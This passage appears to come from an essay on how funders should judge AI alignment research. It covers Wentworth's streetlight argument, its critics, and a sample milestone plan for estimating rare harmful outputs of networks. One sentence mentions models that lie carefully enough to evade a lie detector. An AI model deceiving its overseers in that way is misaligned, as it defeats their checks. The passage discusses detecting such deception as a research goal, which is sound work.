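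Wentworth blamed this mostly on selection. In his example, Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work matters. Wentworth also thought that many people who glimpse a hard problem see no way to begin, turn to an easier one, and justify the choice afterwards.

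Selection of this kind can be very strong, even if the funder never meant to favour easy questions. Suppose 50 researchers work on hard questions and 50 on easy ones, and a funder renews only those with results each year. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results in any year, five researchers on hard questions and 40 on easy ones remain after one renewal. After two renewals, about 98% of the remaining researchers are working on easy questions.

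Critics replied that theory also goes wrong when it lacks feedback. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader called research on agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and argued that alignment became a serious subject only when people began experimenting on real models. Another said that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, so most of them must be wrong, and those who persist may spend years on an irrelevant problem. A third objected that Alice gave up too soon, since no theorem rules out progress on her question. A later reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation.

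Wentworth answered that he does not object to indirect progress. His test is whether the work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed. By that test he was fairly positive about interpretability, which he thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

Debate theory has advanced a good deal since Wentworth used it as an example, so Bob would have plenty to show a funder. The new theorems still rest on untested assumptions about human judges, though, so they don't answer Wentworth's argument. The critics are right that feedback exposes mistakes, as it did when DeepMind's researchers tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. But as Wentworth argues, feedback on an easy question can't show that the question was worth asking.

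DeepMind's team tries to deal with both dangers by naming the real goal first and then choosing a task that stands in for it. They ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had moved towards the goal. They also warn against optimising too hard for the task. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that openly plan to lie, and still miss every model that lies more carefully.

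A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* fairly objects that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. A funder who demands this of everyone will lose some of the most original work. It seems more reasonable to demand it of groups that already have a precise question, and to give the others time to find one.

### A two-year plan for one line of research

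Suppose a funder supports four researchers who want to extend ARC's approach. They hope to estimate how often a trained network will produce a rare harmful output, using structure they record during training. The funder and the group could agree on these milestones:

| By month | Kind of milestone | What the group has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Precise statement | A definition of which estimation methods count as "mechanistic", and a conjecture about trained networks that uses it |
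| 9 | Independent agreement | Outside mathematicians write their own definition from a short description of its purpose, and the two definitions agree on at least 16 of 20 test cases |
| 15 | Special case or barrier result | A proof that a method matches sampling on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, or that no method fitting the definition can |
| 21 | Record with a meaningful threshold | On small networks with every layer trained, estimates of one-in-a-million events to within about 10%, for a tenth of the cost of sampling |
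| 24 | Tool that others use | An outside group has used the definition or the method in a result of its own |

If each verdict in the month-9 test were a coin toss, the two definitions would agree on 16 or more cases only about 0.6% of the time. The month-21 test is demanding because sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million chance to within 10%. Outsiders can check every item, so the funder doesn't have to rely on the group's word or ask for monthly reports.

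The condition for stopping is that by month 15 the group has missed both the agreement test and the special case, and has no barrier result either. Some rough guesses show why missing just one should not be enough. Suppose the funder starts with even odds that the line is sound. A sound line has a 70% chance of passing the agreement test and an unsound one 30%. For the special case or barrier, the chances are 60% and 15%. If the two outcomes are otherwise independent, the funder's confidence changes as follows:

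| Result by month 15 | Chance that the line is sound |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Special case or barrier only | 63% |
| Agreement only | 52% |
| Neither | 17% |

If a group misses only one of the two, the funder will be at least as confident as at the start, so the group should get its full two years. A group that misses both should get a few months' pay to write up what it tried. The last two milestones matter only for deciding whether to renew the grant, and the funder should hardly count it against the group if nobody else has used its tools by month 24.

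AI complicates any plan like this, because a model may be able to prove the special case for a few hundred dollars. Before signing, the funder should give the problem to the best available models for a week or so and choose a harder case if they solve it. Otherwise, reaching the milestone may reflect the models' ability more than the idea's merit. If AI raised the chance of reaching the month-15 milestone to 90% for a sound line and 50% for an unsound one, reaching it would increase the funder's confidence that the line is sound from 50% to only 64%, compared with 80% under the original guesses.

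A group working on a vaguer question, such as what makes a system an agent, could not honestly promise most of these results. Its two-year plan might contain only the first two milestones, with much later dates, and the funder would have to accept that the grant could produce a good definition at most.
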